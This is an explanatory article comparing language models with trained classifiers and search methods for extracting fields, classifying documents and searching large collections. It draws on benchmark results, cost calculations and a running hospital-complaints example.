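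LlamaIndex's ExtractBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in July, is about ten times larger. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working as an agent with tools, reached an F1 of 93.6% across all its documents, and LlamaExtract's best setting reached 95.6%. Zhang and colleagues built much of the reference standard by running several extraction systems on the same document and accepting any value they all agreed on. People settled the disagreements. For those documents, if every system gave the same wrong value, it would count as correct. The scanned forms don't have this problem, because a person checked every field.

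By the autumn, many systems scored above 95% on tests of this kind. In *ExtractBench Pro*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out to make a harder one. Coding agents wrote programs that generated 100 artificial documents, including fund reports, hotel statements and water company audits. The researchers tested a group of extraction systems on each draft and made the draft harder if the systems did too well. The difficulties include terms with a special meaning defined 20 pages away, diagrams that a later note amends, and totals with exceptions. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 running in the company's Claude Code agent, extracted 61 of the 100 documents without an error. It cost 41.2 cents per page, or nearly $11 for a document of average length (26 pages).

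The researchers acknowledge that these documents contain more traps than ordinary paperwork, so an organisation should not expect 39% of its invoices to need correction. Nobody measured how well people would do on the same documents. LlamaIndex also has an interest in the outcome, since LlamaExtract came third and the researchers emphasise that it costs less than the top two.

### Accurate fields and error-free documents

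The test also shows that a high score per field guarantees little about whole documents. If a system gets each field right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes only 37% of 100-field forms without a mistake. At 99.9% per field, it completes 90%. Real errors come in clusters, however. The documents in ExtractBench Pro contain 1,441 values on average, and Opus 5.5 would not have produced any error-free documents if its errors had been spread evenly.

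| System | Value F1 | Documents without error | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 59% | 95.2¢ |
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 61% | 41.2¢ |
| LlamaExtract, highest setting | 92.7% | 56% | 36.6¢ |
| Datalab | 82.5% | 42% | 7.3¢ |
| LlamaExtract, "Agentic" setting | 80.6% | 38% | 3.1¢ |
| Pulse | 72.1% | 19% | 10.5¢ |

Errors cluster because values depend on one another. One of the artificial documents, a report on television advertising, limits the audience points that each programme can contribute. A system that overlooks the limit for one programme gets 21 of the 35 requested figures wrong. In a fund's list of holdings, the latest amendment replaces the earlier tables, and a system that misses the note about this gets 308 of 3,986 values wrong. These mistakes are easier to fix than scattered ones, since a reviewer who spots the overlooked rule can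 correct everything that follows from it.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model, has the higher average in the table, but Opus 5.5 processed two more documents without errors. That difference is too small to mean much, because each system ran only once. On the documents that each got wrong, Opus 5.5 averaged about 82% and Astra about 91%. An accounts department that returns any flawed record to a clerk would choose Opus 5.5, which also costs less than half as much. Someone who only needs most of the values might prefer Astra.

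For 84 of the documents, at least one of the top three systems got everything right, but a user who runs all three still has to work out which output to believe.

The cardiac registry results were more ordinary, with the model's answers differing from the abstractors' in 9% of cases. That is about 15 wrong answers out of 169 for each patient. Few if any forms could have been free of errors, and a hospital that needs accurate forms would have to find the errors in each one.

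### Scanned and historical records

Sometimes the alternative to an imperfect record is no record at all. In the mid-2000s, a group of economic historians wanted a database of the more than half a million patents granted in Germany between 1877 and 1932, but they couldn't afford to pay assistants to type them all in. They settled for about 68,700 patents whose owners had paid to keep them for at least ten years, and even this took several months. The database could show which inventions had lasted, but it left out roughly 90% of the patents.

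One member of that group returned to the material two decades later. In *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans*, Griesshaber and Streb (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google has since replaced, to extract the number, owner, place, title and date of all 306,070 patents in scans of the German patent registers from 1877 to 1918. The 9,562 pages are in two columns, partly in Gothic type, with 20 to 50 patents on each. Griesshaber and Streb calculate that using the models was more than 795 times faster and more than 205 times cheaper than using research assistants.

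To check the models' work, research assistants transcribed 41 randomly chosen pages, one from each year's volume. Many of the differences between the two versions turned out to be the assistants' mistakes, so the researchers prepared a corrected transcription and scored both versions against it, and the models' version was more accurate. The sample covers 0.4% of the pages, and Griesshaber and Streb call the evidence tentative.

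Tables are harder than lists, because a number means nothing without its row and column. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Credibly Transform the Creation of Panel Data*, extracted data from old tables of vehicle registrations by county. Ordinary text-recognition software split the first row of Michigan's 1923 table, for Alcona County, over several lines, which put every later figure out of line with its county. According to Ferrara (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Using Large Language Models and Generative AI*, language models cut critical errors of this type from about 40% to under 1%, and an economic analysis of the resulting data matched one based on hand-coded data. The models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024 and long obsolete, still misread some figures.

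Misplaced numbers are easy to miss because each one looks right. *TableVision* (2026) tested text-recognition programs on election returns from several old volumes, including Iowa's. On clean pages the programs reproduced up to 99.0% of the printed digits but put at most 83.7% of the figures in the right row and column. If a column slips sideways, one candidate's votes appear under another's name. Comparing a column's sum with its printed total would catch a figure that moved to a different column, but not a whole column that moved together with its total.

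Language models can also introduce plausible errors when they correct garbled text. In *Using large language models for preprocessing and information extraction from unstructured text*, Schwitter (2025) had Command R+, a 2024 model from Cohere, correct garbled scans of American newspapers from 1861 and list the brides and grooms in the wedding notices. It recovered most of the names in the four examples. One bride appeared in the scanned text as "8aiiaii Vincent", and the model changed this to Sallie Vincent, but the original page has Sarah. By replacing the garbled name with a plausible one, the model removed the sign that would have led a researcher to look it up.

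### Which facts models extract reliably

In these tests, models did best on facts that appear in one place in the document and have only one reasonable reading. Discharge prescriptions and patent numbers fit this description, but a patient's time of arrival does not.

For *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues spent eight months helping seven cancer research teams set up their own extraction tasks with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Twelve of the 14 tasks ran into difficulties. Some of these difficulties were easy to fix, such as duplicate entries or a collection that included the wrong patients. Four tasks still had unsolved problems at the end, and three of those required the model to combine facts from different notes. To tell whether a cancer had come back, the model had to reconcile pathology reports with scans, and the notes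 often conflicted. To find the stage of a cancer before treatment, it first had to find out when treatment began. It also couldn't count the places a cancer had spread to when they were recorded in different notes.

Ordinary code can sometimes do the combining. One team wanted the highest stage each patient's cancer had reached, so they had the model extract every stage mentioned and then used code to pick the highest. Similarly, the hospital can ask the model for the price of Mrs Okafor's pair of hearing aids, the number lost and the number found, all of which are in the letter, and calculate the £620 in code.

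When a question can be read in several ways, a person needs to decide which meaning to use before giving it to the model. "Did the cancer come back?" could refer to the original site or anywhere in the body, and one of Sivaraman's teams had to specify the original site. Matheson and colleagues found that the model scored only 68% on whether a patient had ever had a heart attack, partly because some patients had reported one that no test had confirmed. People who extract trial results for systematic reviews also have to decide which date to use when a paper gives an outcome at several.

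One result doesn't fit this pattern. Sivaraman's teams had no trouble with two tasks, and one of them was an open question that would seem to allow many readings: what had kept patients from having a colonoscopy? But the researchers judged those answers by looking them over, without scoring them against a reference standard, so they may have accepted some wrong ones.

A model's errors are easier to find when someone can check the extracted fact against another source, though such facts are not necessarily easier to extract. The German registers list patents in numerical order within each class, so a misread number will often be out of sequence. Staff can compare a discharge prescription with the pharmacy order. Sometimes the other source makes the model unnecessary. The model in the cardiac study scored 100% on patients' sex, but the hospital already had this in its registration system, where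 a simple database query would have found it.

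## When is a language model the right tool for sorting documents into categories?

In the lung cancer study by Pathak and colleagues, a small encoder beat five language models after people had labelled 286 reports to train and test it. The same choice arises in classification. The hospital can type its categories (waiting times, staff attitude, medication errors) into a prompt and have a language model sort all 10,000 letters today, or it can pay people to label some of the letters and train an encoder on them to sort the rest for almost nothing.

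### The argument for training a small model, and the reply

*Against LLM maximalism* is a 2023 essay from Explosion, the company behind the text-processing library spaCy. It describes an "LLM maximalist" as someone who gives the language model the whole task as directly as possible, avoids splitting it into steps, and trusts newer models to fix whatever goes wrong.

Explosion recommends "LLM pragmatism", in which a team splits the task into steps and builds a prototype from prompts. The team then picks one step, spends two to five hours labelling documents for it, and measures the prototype on them. Next, it uses the language model to help label training data and trains a small model to take over the step. The goal is "to call out to LLMs as little as possible during runtime" and to let them "train their own cheaper and more reliable replacements".

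Explosion, which sells labelling software and so gains when people take its advice, recommends a separate classifier partly because in 2023 a language model took seconds to answer and cost too much to run on every post from a social network. Its other reasons concern software design and accuracy. If one prompt summarises what people say about a company and another lists the posts that mention it, the two prompts will not find exactly the same posts, so the summary will not match the list. A separate classifier gives both steps the same posts. Explosion also expects a small model to beat a language model at classification after a few hundred labelled examples.

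Advice against using a language model often assumes a steady flow of documents, settled categories, and people who label better than the model does. A hospital with one box of letters has no steady flow, and its managers may not know which categories they want until they have seen a first attempt. They also can't assume that the people available will label better. Esade's *LLMs outperforming humans in complex text analysis is good news for researchers* reports a test by Vicente Bermejo, a professor at the business school, and three colleagues. They gave 210 Spanish news articles about a government programme to 146 people and to four models from 2023 and 2024, all now obsolete. The questions included whether an article criticised the town council and who made the criticism. Every model beat the people on every task, and running all four cost less than $15 in total. At the participants' median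 pace, one person would have needed about 20 hours to read all the articles.

A small model trained on the participants' labels would have learned their mistakes too. But each participant read only three articles, so a team that codes complaints every week would probably make fewer mistakes.

### Results on standard datasets

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares three fine-tuned encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT) with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four public datasets that have been in use for years. The scores below are F1 in percent, averaged over the categories. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the table gives the higher of the zero-shot and few-shot scores.

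| Dataset | Task | Training labels | Best encoder | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Is a film review positive? | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 | Is a phrase from a review positive? | 47,144 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 94.4 |
| AG News | Which of four news topics? | 120,000 | 94.6 | 89.7 | 91.4 |
| DBpedia | Which of 14 kinds of thing? | 560,000 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 98.8 |

The encoders did best on news topics and DBpedia, tied with Sonnet 4.5 on phrases, and lost to both language models on film reviews. Valdes Gonzalez concludes that encoders should be the default, a conclusion that depends more on price than on accuracy. At January 2026 prices, classifying a million documents cost $5 to $33 with an encoder and $192 to $2,702 with a language model. On three datasets the language models typically took about 2 to 14 times as long as the encoders, and on film reviews GPT-4o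 was faster than BERT or RoBERTa. These measurements don't support Valdes Gonzalez's claim that encoders were 10 to 100 times faster. GPT-4o was nearly two years old when the study came out, and Anthropic has since replaced Sonnet 4.5.

Datasets like these favour trained models. Few organisations have 25,000 labelled documents, let alone 560,000. The test documents also come from the same source as the training documents and are labelled in the same way, so an encoder can learn patterns specific to that collection. For example, AG News files a story about Apple's plan to open a second shop in Japan under science and technology, though many readers would file it under business. An encoder trained on 120,000 examples can learn this convention. The prompts for the language models named the four categories without defining them, and the few-shot version added only one labelled example of each,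 including this Apple story.

Public datasets may also give language models an advantage, because the models could have read the documents and their labels during training. Outsiders can't rule this out, because the companies do not publish their training data. The two studies that looked for the effect found little sign of it. In *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2024) suspected that GPT-4o had memorised a set of folktales, on which it did surprisingly well. They found no evidence that memorisation had raised its score. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) gave models the first part of online posts and had them complete the rest. After adjusting for differences between datasets, they found that models that reproduced more of the text were no better at labelling it.

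*Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) compares two models at sorting free-text survey answers from Walmart into 16 categories, such as shifts, benefits and equipment. RoBERTa, trained on 21,000 labelled answers, reached an F1 of 96%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reached 79% at first and 83% at best, after the researchers varied the number of examples and answers in each prompt. RoBERTa classified 10,000 answers in 12 minutes, while GPT-3.5 took nearly six hours. But the researchers estimate that the labels for RoBERTa cost $11,000, while GPT-3.5 cost $16. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and was long outdated when the study appeared, so the 13-point gap is weak evidence about current models.

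### Results with models from 2026

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 language models, without giving them any examples, on 18 labelling tasks from the social sciences, such as spotting misinformation or judging how polite a request is. It compared their scores with those of a RoBERTa model that another team had fine-tuned in 2023 and tested on the same items. Across 14 of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in 2026 and since replaced, scored higher than the RoBERTa model on seven and lower on seven.

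Three of Fable's wins don't count for much, because the encoder had learned almost nothing. On a 2-way persuasion task, for example, the encoder scored 33.3, while random guessing gets 50. The encoder won seven of the other 11 tasks. The largest gap was on empathy in peer-support conversations, where the encoder scored 71.6 and Fable scored 29.9, slightly below random guessing. Fable was far better at detecting whether a word had changed its meaning, scoring 82.2 to the encoder's 62.3.

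On familiar judgments, the best current language models perform about as well as trained encoders. In *NEPSEE* (2026), which tests whether models can classify Nepali sentences as positive, negative or neutral, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.896 without any training examples. That was 0.019 higher than a fine-tuned Nepali encoder, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) describes a cheaper kind of model, the "decision model", which takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for every option in one step without writing any text. The first commercial one, TypeSafe's Jev, went on sale in September 2026. Ibrahim and Zaki found that Jev scored below the best language model on 14 of 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 points, but cost a median of 44 times less.

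Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, took 24 published studies and replaced the classifier in each with Jev, which had instructions but no examples. They kept the original test items and scoring. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets. These included all eight where the original method had not learned from the study's own labels, but only four of the 38 where it had. The researchers deliberately included many hard tasks, so 12 of 46 is not an estimate for tasks in general. The difference between the two groups is more useful, since it suggests that an organisation without labels loses little by starting with a prompt.

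They then measured how much 500 labels help on 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short. The gap here is the difference in performance between Jev with only instructions and the published classifier, which had usually been trained on far more labels.

| Method | Cost to build, without labels | Median share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, with its probabilities adjusted | $0.04 | 23% |
| Jev, with questions that a program rewrote and tested | $1.66 | 72% |
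| Fine-tuned encoder | 0.37 hours on one graphics processor | 59% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B | 1.03 hours on one graphics processor | 97% |

Adjusting the probabilities took only 400 labels, but the other three methods needed several hundred more to choose between versions, for a total of up to 1,500. Explosion's claim about a few hundred examples roughly holds up here, since the encoder usually beat Jev's first attempt. But the best trained model was Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion weights that anyone can download, so a team training its own classifier no longer has to choose a small model.

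### Categories with unwritten rules

Šuppa and Kopčan attributed 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls mainly to rules that the labellers had followed but the category names did not convey. For example, one dataset of hateful posts has a category called "Incitement to Violence", which its labellers also used for posts that praise hate groups or claim supremacy for the writer's own group. The labellers put 150 of the test posts in this category, while Jev, which applied the name literally, put only 85 there.

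Writing down the missing rules solves only part of the problem, because much of what a classifier learns from labelled examples is hard to put into a sentence. When the researchers added sentences stating such rules to Jev's questions, its scores rose by 2.5 points on average. Their full procedure, which also rewrote the questions and fitted a small formula to Jev's answers, added 14.4 points. A language model drafted the list of causes and one of the researchers checked it, so the figure of 18 is approximate.

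Jev also did worse when there were many categories. It typically reached 87% of the published score with ten or fewer, but 61% with a hundred or more. It won none of the five comparisons with more than 300 categories.

Bamman and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2024 with tasks from literary studies. They gave GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, all now obsolete, a description of each task and ten examples, and trained other models on up to 4,191 labelled texts. These are the accuracies on six of the ten tasks:

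| Task | Always giving the commonest answer | Best prompted model | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 70 folktale types? | 3.3% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Does the text treat a machine as alive? | 64.1% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| Is a passage stream of consciousness? | 50.0% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| Does a sentence introduce an invented technology? | 55.6% | 76.1% | 87.9% |
| Is a poem a haiku? | 52.9% | 81.3% | 99.2% |
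| Is a story remembered, imagined or retold? | 40.5% | 41.2% | 68.2% |

Scholars have catalogued folktale types for a century, so a language model's pretraining data contains a great deal about them, while the labelled training set had only about five tales per type. The sentences about invented technology come from a study of "technological strangeness" in science fiction, a category its researchers had made up. In that study, training on 609 labelled sentences worked better than prompting.

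Haiku is well known, however, and the prompted models still did badly on it. The trained models may have relied on layout. RoBERTa and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B were almost perfect, while BERT, which normally discards the line breaks that the other two keep, scored only 78.2%. If the two groups of poems were laid out differently, a trained model could tell them apart from the line breaks alone, which would raise its score on this collection but not help on any other.

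Šuppa and Kopčan could not tell from a task's description whether its categories would be plain. The hospital's "waiting times" category looks plain until someone has to decide whether a painkiller that came four hours late belongs there or under medication errors. The quickest way to find out is to label a few hundred letters and compare.

### When a model keeps its own definition

Explaining a category's special meaning in the prompt may not be enough. The prompt only adds text for the model to predict from, and the model has already learned the meanings a word like "toxic" had in its training data.

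Casanova and colleagues, at the California Institute of Technology, tested how far a prompt can override those meanings. They used nine models, none newer than early 2025, and five collections of online posts, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive. Their summary for general readers, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), gives the example "you are awful at this". A gaming site might call this comment toxic because it disrupts play, but it is not hate speech, because it doesn't attack anyone's race or religion.

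Researchers first asked each model to explain the category in its own words, then used embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) to measure how close the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Models with closer explanations labelled more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. The researchers then took the posts each model had mislabelled when given only the category's name, and added definitions, examples or both to the prompt. This corrected 34.8% of the errors, but only 20.8% of those where the model's stated confidence was above 90%. Average accuracy rose only from 80.3% to 82.0% with the dataset's own definition, so the added information must also have turned many right answers into wrong ones.

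Some of the remaining errors are probably labelling mistakes in the datasets. A good model will confidently disagree with a wrong label, and no prompt should change its answer. Accuracy also rose slightly, to 82.6%, when the researchers swapped in a hate-speech definition from a different dataset, which suggests that the labellers had not always followed their own definition.

The models did respond to definitions. A narrow definition made them flag too few posts, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and most of the broad ones made them flag too many. Their stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% with every definition, so a user could not tell from it that they had pasted in the wrong one.

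Šuppa and Kopčan cite evidence that Jev can follow an option's name and ignore its description. If the hospital wants a category to cover only rudeness, it should call it "rudeness" rather than "staff attitude".

### How many documents justify training?

Training a small model has a fixed cost, F, mostly for labels and an engineer's time. The small model then costs cS per document, and the language model costs cL. For N documents the bills are F + N × cS and N × cL, and they are equal when

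N* = F / (cL − cS)

Above N* documents, the small model is cheaper. F should leave out the labels needed for testing, since both methods need those.

Suppose that F is $7,500, cL is $0.002 and cS is $0.00002. Then N* is 7,500 / 0.00198, or about 3.8 million documents, which is 380 times the hospital's box. With measured prices and the same F, the result varies widely:

| Language model | cL | cS | N* |
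|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on film reviews, January 2026 | $0.00117 | $0.000033 | 6.6 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on short news stories, January 2026 | $0.00044 | $0.00001 | 17 million |
| Jev on a typical test item, November 2026 | $0.00005 | $0.00001 | 190 million |

The encoder prices are Valdes Gonzalez's estimates for RoBERTa, and the last row reuses the news-story price. If the strongest language models cost 44 times as much as Jev, as in Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, they cost about $0.0022 per document and N* is 3.4 million. On short texts, Jev can cost less than the encoder. At $0.042 per million tokens, a film review of about 330 tokens costs $0.000014, which is less than BERT or RoBERTa cost on the rented processors in Valdes Gonzalez's test. An encoder that processes many documents at once would be cheaper than Jev, but the savings would take a very long time to repay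 the $7,500.

The fixed cost can also be smaller. Šuppa and Kopčan used at most 1,500 labels. Walmart's estimate works out at roughly 40 to 50 cents per label, so those would cost under $800, and the rest of F would pay for the engineer. If F is $2,000, training becomes cheaper than using a strong language model after about 900,000 documents. Lawyers reviewing millions of documents for a single lawsuit can reach that number, but most organisations with a filing problem cannot. If the categories change, the organisation has to pay part of F again, so N should count only the documents that arrive before the next change.

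The formula assumes that both methods make equally many mistakes. If the language model's error rate is eL, the small model's is eS and each mistake costs k, then

N* = F / (cL − cS + k × (eL − eS))

On the news stories, Sonnet 4.5 made 3.3 percentage points more errors than RoBERTa. If a mistake costs a dollar, those extra errors cost an average of 3.3 cents per story, about 75 times the price of running Sonnet 4.5 on it, and N* falls from 17 million to about 230,000. For a box of 10,000 letters, a mistake would have to cost about $23 before training paid off. A missed medication error could easily cost more than that. But RoBERTa had 120,000 labels to learn from, and the hospital would not get the same advantage for $7,500. When the language model is more accurate, as on the film reviews, the cost of mistakes makes training less worthwhile.

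Some organisations train a model for reasons other than cost. They may need an answer within a fraction of a second, or have to show years later how a document got its label. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent identical requests to Jev twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed, whereas a stored encoder gives the same label every time. Organisations that only need to keep documents on their own machines can run an open language model there without training anything.

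### Using both

A small model can also label most documents and pass the uncertain ones to a large model. At Walmart, Mathur and colleagues ran RoBERTa on every answer and sent an answer to GPT-3.5 only when RoBERTa's confidence was below 0.5. F1 rose from 96% to 97.5%, at 4.4% of the cost of running GPT-3.5 on everything. GPT-3.5 improved the results on these few answers even though it was much worse than RoBERTa overall.

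The same arrangement works without labels for training. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's answer when its confidence was high and sent the remaining documents to a language model. The combination did as well as the language model alone, or better, at a quarter to half of the cost.

Consulting a second model only when the first has low confidence depends on the first having low confidence in the answers it gets wrong. Jev's confidence was informative on most of the tasks, but on empathy, Jev was right only 38% of the time when it was more than 90% confident, no better than always giving the most common answer. A system that relied on this confidence would have kept those wrong answers without consulting the second model. This is likely to happen whenever the first model has misunderstood a category, and the hospital can detect it only by checking some of the confident answers against its own labels.

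The language model can also label the training data for a smaller model, as Explosion suggests. At the price Walmart paid, GPT-3.5 would have labelled 21,000 answers for about $34, compared with $11,000 for people. But the smaller model learns the language model's consistent mistakes. GPT-3.5 put the one-word answer "Snack" under "no complaint", while the survey's own labels put it under benefits. If it did that every time, RoBERTa would have learned to do it too. Occasional mistakes in both directions do less harm, because they partly cancel out in training. Consistent mistakes also distort any statistics later calculated from the labels.

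Explosion's remedy is to have people correct the model's labels before training, which should be quicker than labelling from scratch, though a tired reviewer may accept a plausible wrong label. The hospital could also check 50 letters in each category before it labels the rest. If letters about late painkillers keep appearing under waiting times, it can add a sentence to the prompt and run all 10,000 letters again at little cost.

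## Do language models make searching large document collections better?

When a model extracts fields from a letter or sorts it into a category, someone can compare the result with the letter. Search errors are harder to notice, because the worst ones are documents that never appear in the results. Many of these errors come from an old problem: the searcher and the writer use different words for the same thing. In Blair and Maron's study, lawyers searched for "trap correction" and missed documents that called the device an "air truck".

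Changing the number of words in the query doesn't solve this, because longer queries match fewer irrelevant pages but miss more of the relevant ones. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which tests people and language models on 800 PDF files, searching for single words from a question typically matched about 4,000 of the 18,619 pages, almost all of them irrelevant. Three-word phrases typically matched about one page, but missed about half of the pages that people needed to answer the questions.

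### How the search methods work

Since the 1990s, search engines have used a formula called BM25 to score every document and list the highest-scoring first. A missing search term lowers a document's score but doesn't exclude it. Older systems filtered documents instead, so in STAIRS, a search that required five terms excluded any document that lacked even one.

BM25 gives each query word a rarity weight and a frequency weight, multiplies the two, and adds up the results. The rarity weight is roughly the one in tf-idf, the logarithm (here the natural one) of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. If "commode" appears in 100 of the hospital's 10,000 letters and "ward" in 6,000, their rarity weights are 4.6 and 0.5. The frequency weight rises with each repetition of the word, but by less each time, and is lower in long documents. With the usual settings, which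 *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses, a word that occurs once in a letter of average length gets a frequency weight of 1. Two occurrences give 1.4, ten give 2.0, and the weight never exceeds 2.2. A letter of average length therefore scores 4.6 for one mention of "commode" and 1.0 for ten of "ward".

Embedding search, also called dense retrieval, can connect "slipped" with "fell", which BM25 can't. A model turns each document or passage into a list of numbers, often about a thousand of them, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system does the same to the query and returns the documents whose lists are closest. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on short descriptions of people's tastes. They then replaced the words in the descriptions with synonyms, such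 as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and the score of Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 38.9%.

Embedding search can confuse texts that have similar meanings but different facts. If one memo has last year's price and another has this year's, it may return either. Many systems therefore run a keyword search as well and merge the two lists, which is called hybrid search. A common way to merge them is to score each document 1 / (60 + its rank) in each list and add the two scores. A letter that comes fifth in both lists scores 2/65, or 0.031, and ranks above a letter that comes first in one and fortieth in the other, which scores 1/61 + 1/100, or 0.026.

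A reranker then compares the query with each of the top results and reorders them. Because it processes both texts together, it can distinguish a letter about a visitor who fell from one about a patient who fell. It is too slow to run on a whole collection, and it can't recover a document that the earlier search missed.

Methods that use meaning do clearly better when a question shares few words with the documents that answer it. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on six test sets, four of which require reasoning to connect the question with the document. On a 0-to-100 scale that rewards ranking relevant documents near the top, BM25 averaged 20.3, a 2024 OpenAI embedding model 33.1, and the best reranker 47.0.

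All of these methods return documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program puts the top passages into a language model's prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. In agentic search, the model issues a query, uses the results to choose the next one, and repeats this until it can answer or reaches a limit on attempts.

### What one embedding cannot represent

However well it is trained, an embedding model with a fixed embedding size cannot return every combination of documents from a large enough collection. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, which placed every document on a circle, and each query returned the two nearest documents. If documents A, B, C and D sit in that order around the circle, a query can return A and B, or B and C, but never A and C, because B or D is always closer than one of them. With a third number, queries could return any pair of the four,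 but not every pair in a larger collection.

Weller and colleagues proved a general version. They assumed that any combination of *k* documents out of *n* might be the right answer to some query, and that relevant documents must outscore irrelevant ones by a fixed gap. Each combination then needs its own query, and the queries must stay a minimum distance apart, which limits how many fit in a given number of dimensions (the length of the list). For a gap of 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, the number of dimensions must be at least the logarithm of the number of combinations divided by the logarithm of 11. A collection of 10,000 documents has about 50 million pairs, so handling every pair takes at least 17.7 / 2.4 dimensions, which rounds up to 8. Sets of 1,000 documents from a million need at least 3,296. The largest embeddings researchers use have about 4,096 dimensions, and web search engines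 mostly use fewer than 1,000.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues at MIT (2026) think the number of dimensions matters less than this suggests. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, they proved that embeddings can achieve nearly the best possible gap with a number of dimensions that grows only logarithmically with the collection's size. The two proofs are compatible. In both, the required number of dimensions rises slowly with the size of the collection and much faster with the number of relevant documents per query. The limit is therefore more likely to affect a search for every letter about falls than a search for one particular letter.

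Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 descriptions such as "Jon likes Hawaiian pizza, sports cars" and queries such as "who likes apples?". Each query had two right answers. The best embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right answers into their top 100 results, while BM25 was close to perfect. The theorem probably doesn't explain these failures, because the models also failed on a version with only 46 documents. Weller and colleagues had found that 12 dimensions are enough to represent that version, and the models had up to 4,096. More likely, the models' training had not prepared them to keep dozens of unrelated facts separate within one list of numbers.

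Two alternatives avoid the limit. One is to put the whole collection in a language model's prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a since-superseded Google model, read all 46 documents this way and answered all 1,000 queries correctly. The other is to store several embeddings per document, often one for each word or part of a word. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) proves that for some collections a single embedding per document would have to be exponentially long, while several embeddings of moderate total size are enough.

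### From a thousand documents to half a million

Most comparisons of search methods use a collection of one size. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (July 2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues varied the size. They used an artificial archive of a fictional company, with emails, chat threads, support tickets, meeting transcripts and code reviews, and 500 questions about it. The smallest collection had 1,144 documents, including every document needed for the answers and hundreds of decoys, such as documents on the right subject with an outdated fact. The researchers then added other documents in 27 steps until the collection reached 511,959. The questions, relevant documents and decoys stayed the same throughout.

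Qwen3.6-27B answered the questions for every search method. For BM25 and embedding search, it received the top five passages. For agentic search, it worked without an index, with a limit of 80 model calls per question. It could list folders, open files, or search for an exact string and get up to 30 matching file names. A second model scored the answers out of 100 for correctness and completeness.

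| Documents | BM25 | Agent reading raw files | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 58.1 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 51.0 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 58.9 | 40.7 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 30.7 | 29.9 |

The agent's lead at the smallest collection size was within the margin of error, and it used 39 times as many tokens per question as BM25 (226,000 versus 5,800). BM25 caught up at around 7,000 documents and led at every larger size. At full size, the agent ran out of calls on 31% of the questions and also did worse on the ones it finished.

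Wang and colleagues also tested systems that have a language model go through every document in advance and link the people, projects and events in a graph. The best of these, HippoRAG 2, scored 66.2 on the smallest collection. At 131,876 documents, it scored 41.0 after using 724 million tokens to build its graph. The researchers estimated that another system, LightRAG, would take about four years on one server to process the full archive.

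The agent found relevant documents less often than BM25 but used them better when it did. On a sample of 150 questions over the full collection, it found at least one relevant document 39.0% of the time, against 71.6% for BM25. The agent scored 85.9 on the questions where it found one, and BM25 scored 73.8 on the questions where BM25 found one. An exact search for a common string in half a million files returns 30 file names in no useful order, and a model can't tell from the names which file to open.

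Wang and colleagues therefore ran a control on the same 150 questions in which the agent kept its model, software and 80 calls but searched with BM25.

| Method | Score at 1,144 documents | Score at 511,959 | Model calls per question at full size | Tokens per question at full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, one search | 81.3 | 54.8 | 1 | 5,800 |
| Agent reading raw files | 87.1 | 36.9 | 36.1 | 895,000 |
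| Agent with BM25 | 90.1 | 69.4 | 5.8 | 101,000 |

(These scores come from a separate scoring session, so they are not comparable with those in the previous table.)

The agent with BM25 did best at both sizes. Its first query had to be the original question, so it started with the same five passages that plain BM25 returned. The 14.6-point gain at full size therefore came from what the model did next, when it rewrote the query, opened documents to read more, or decided that it had enough information. The agent used 17 times as many tokens as a single BM25 search.

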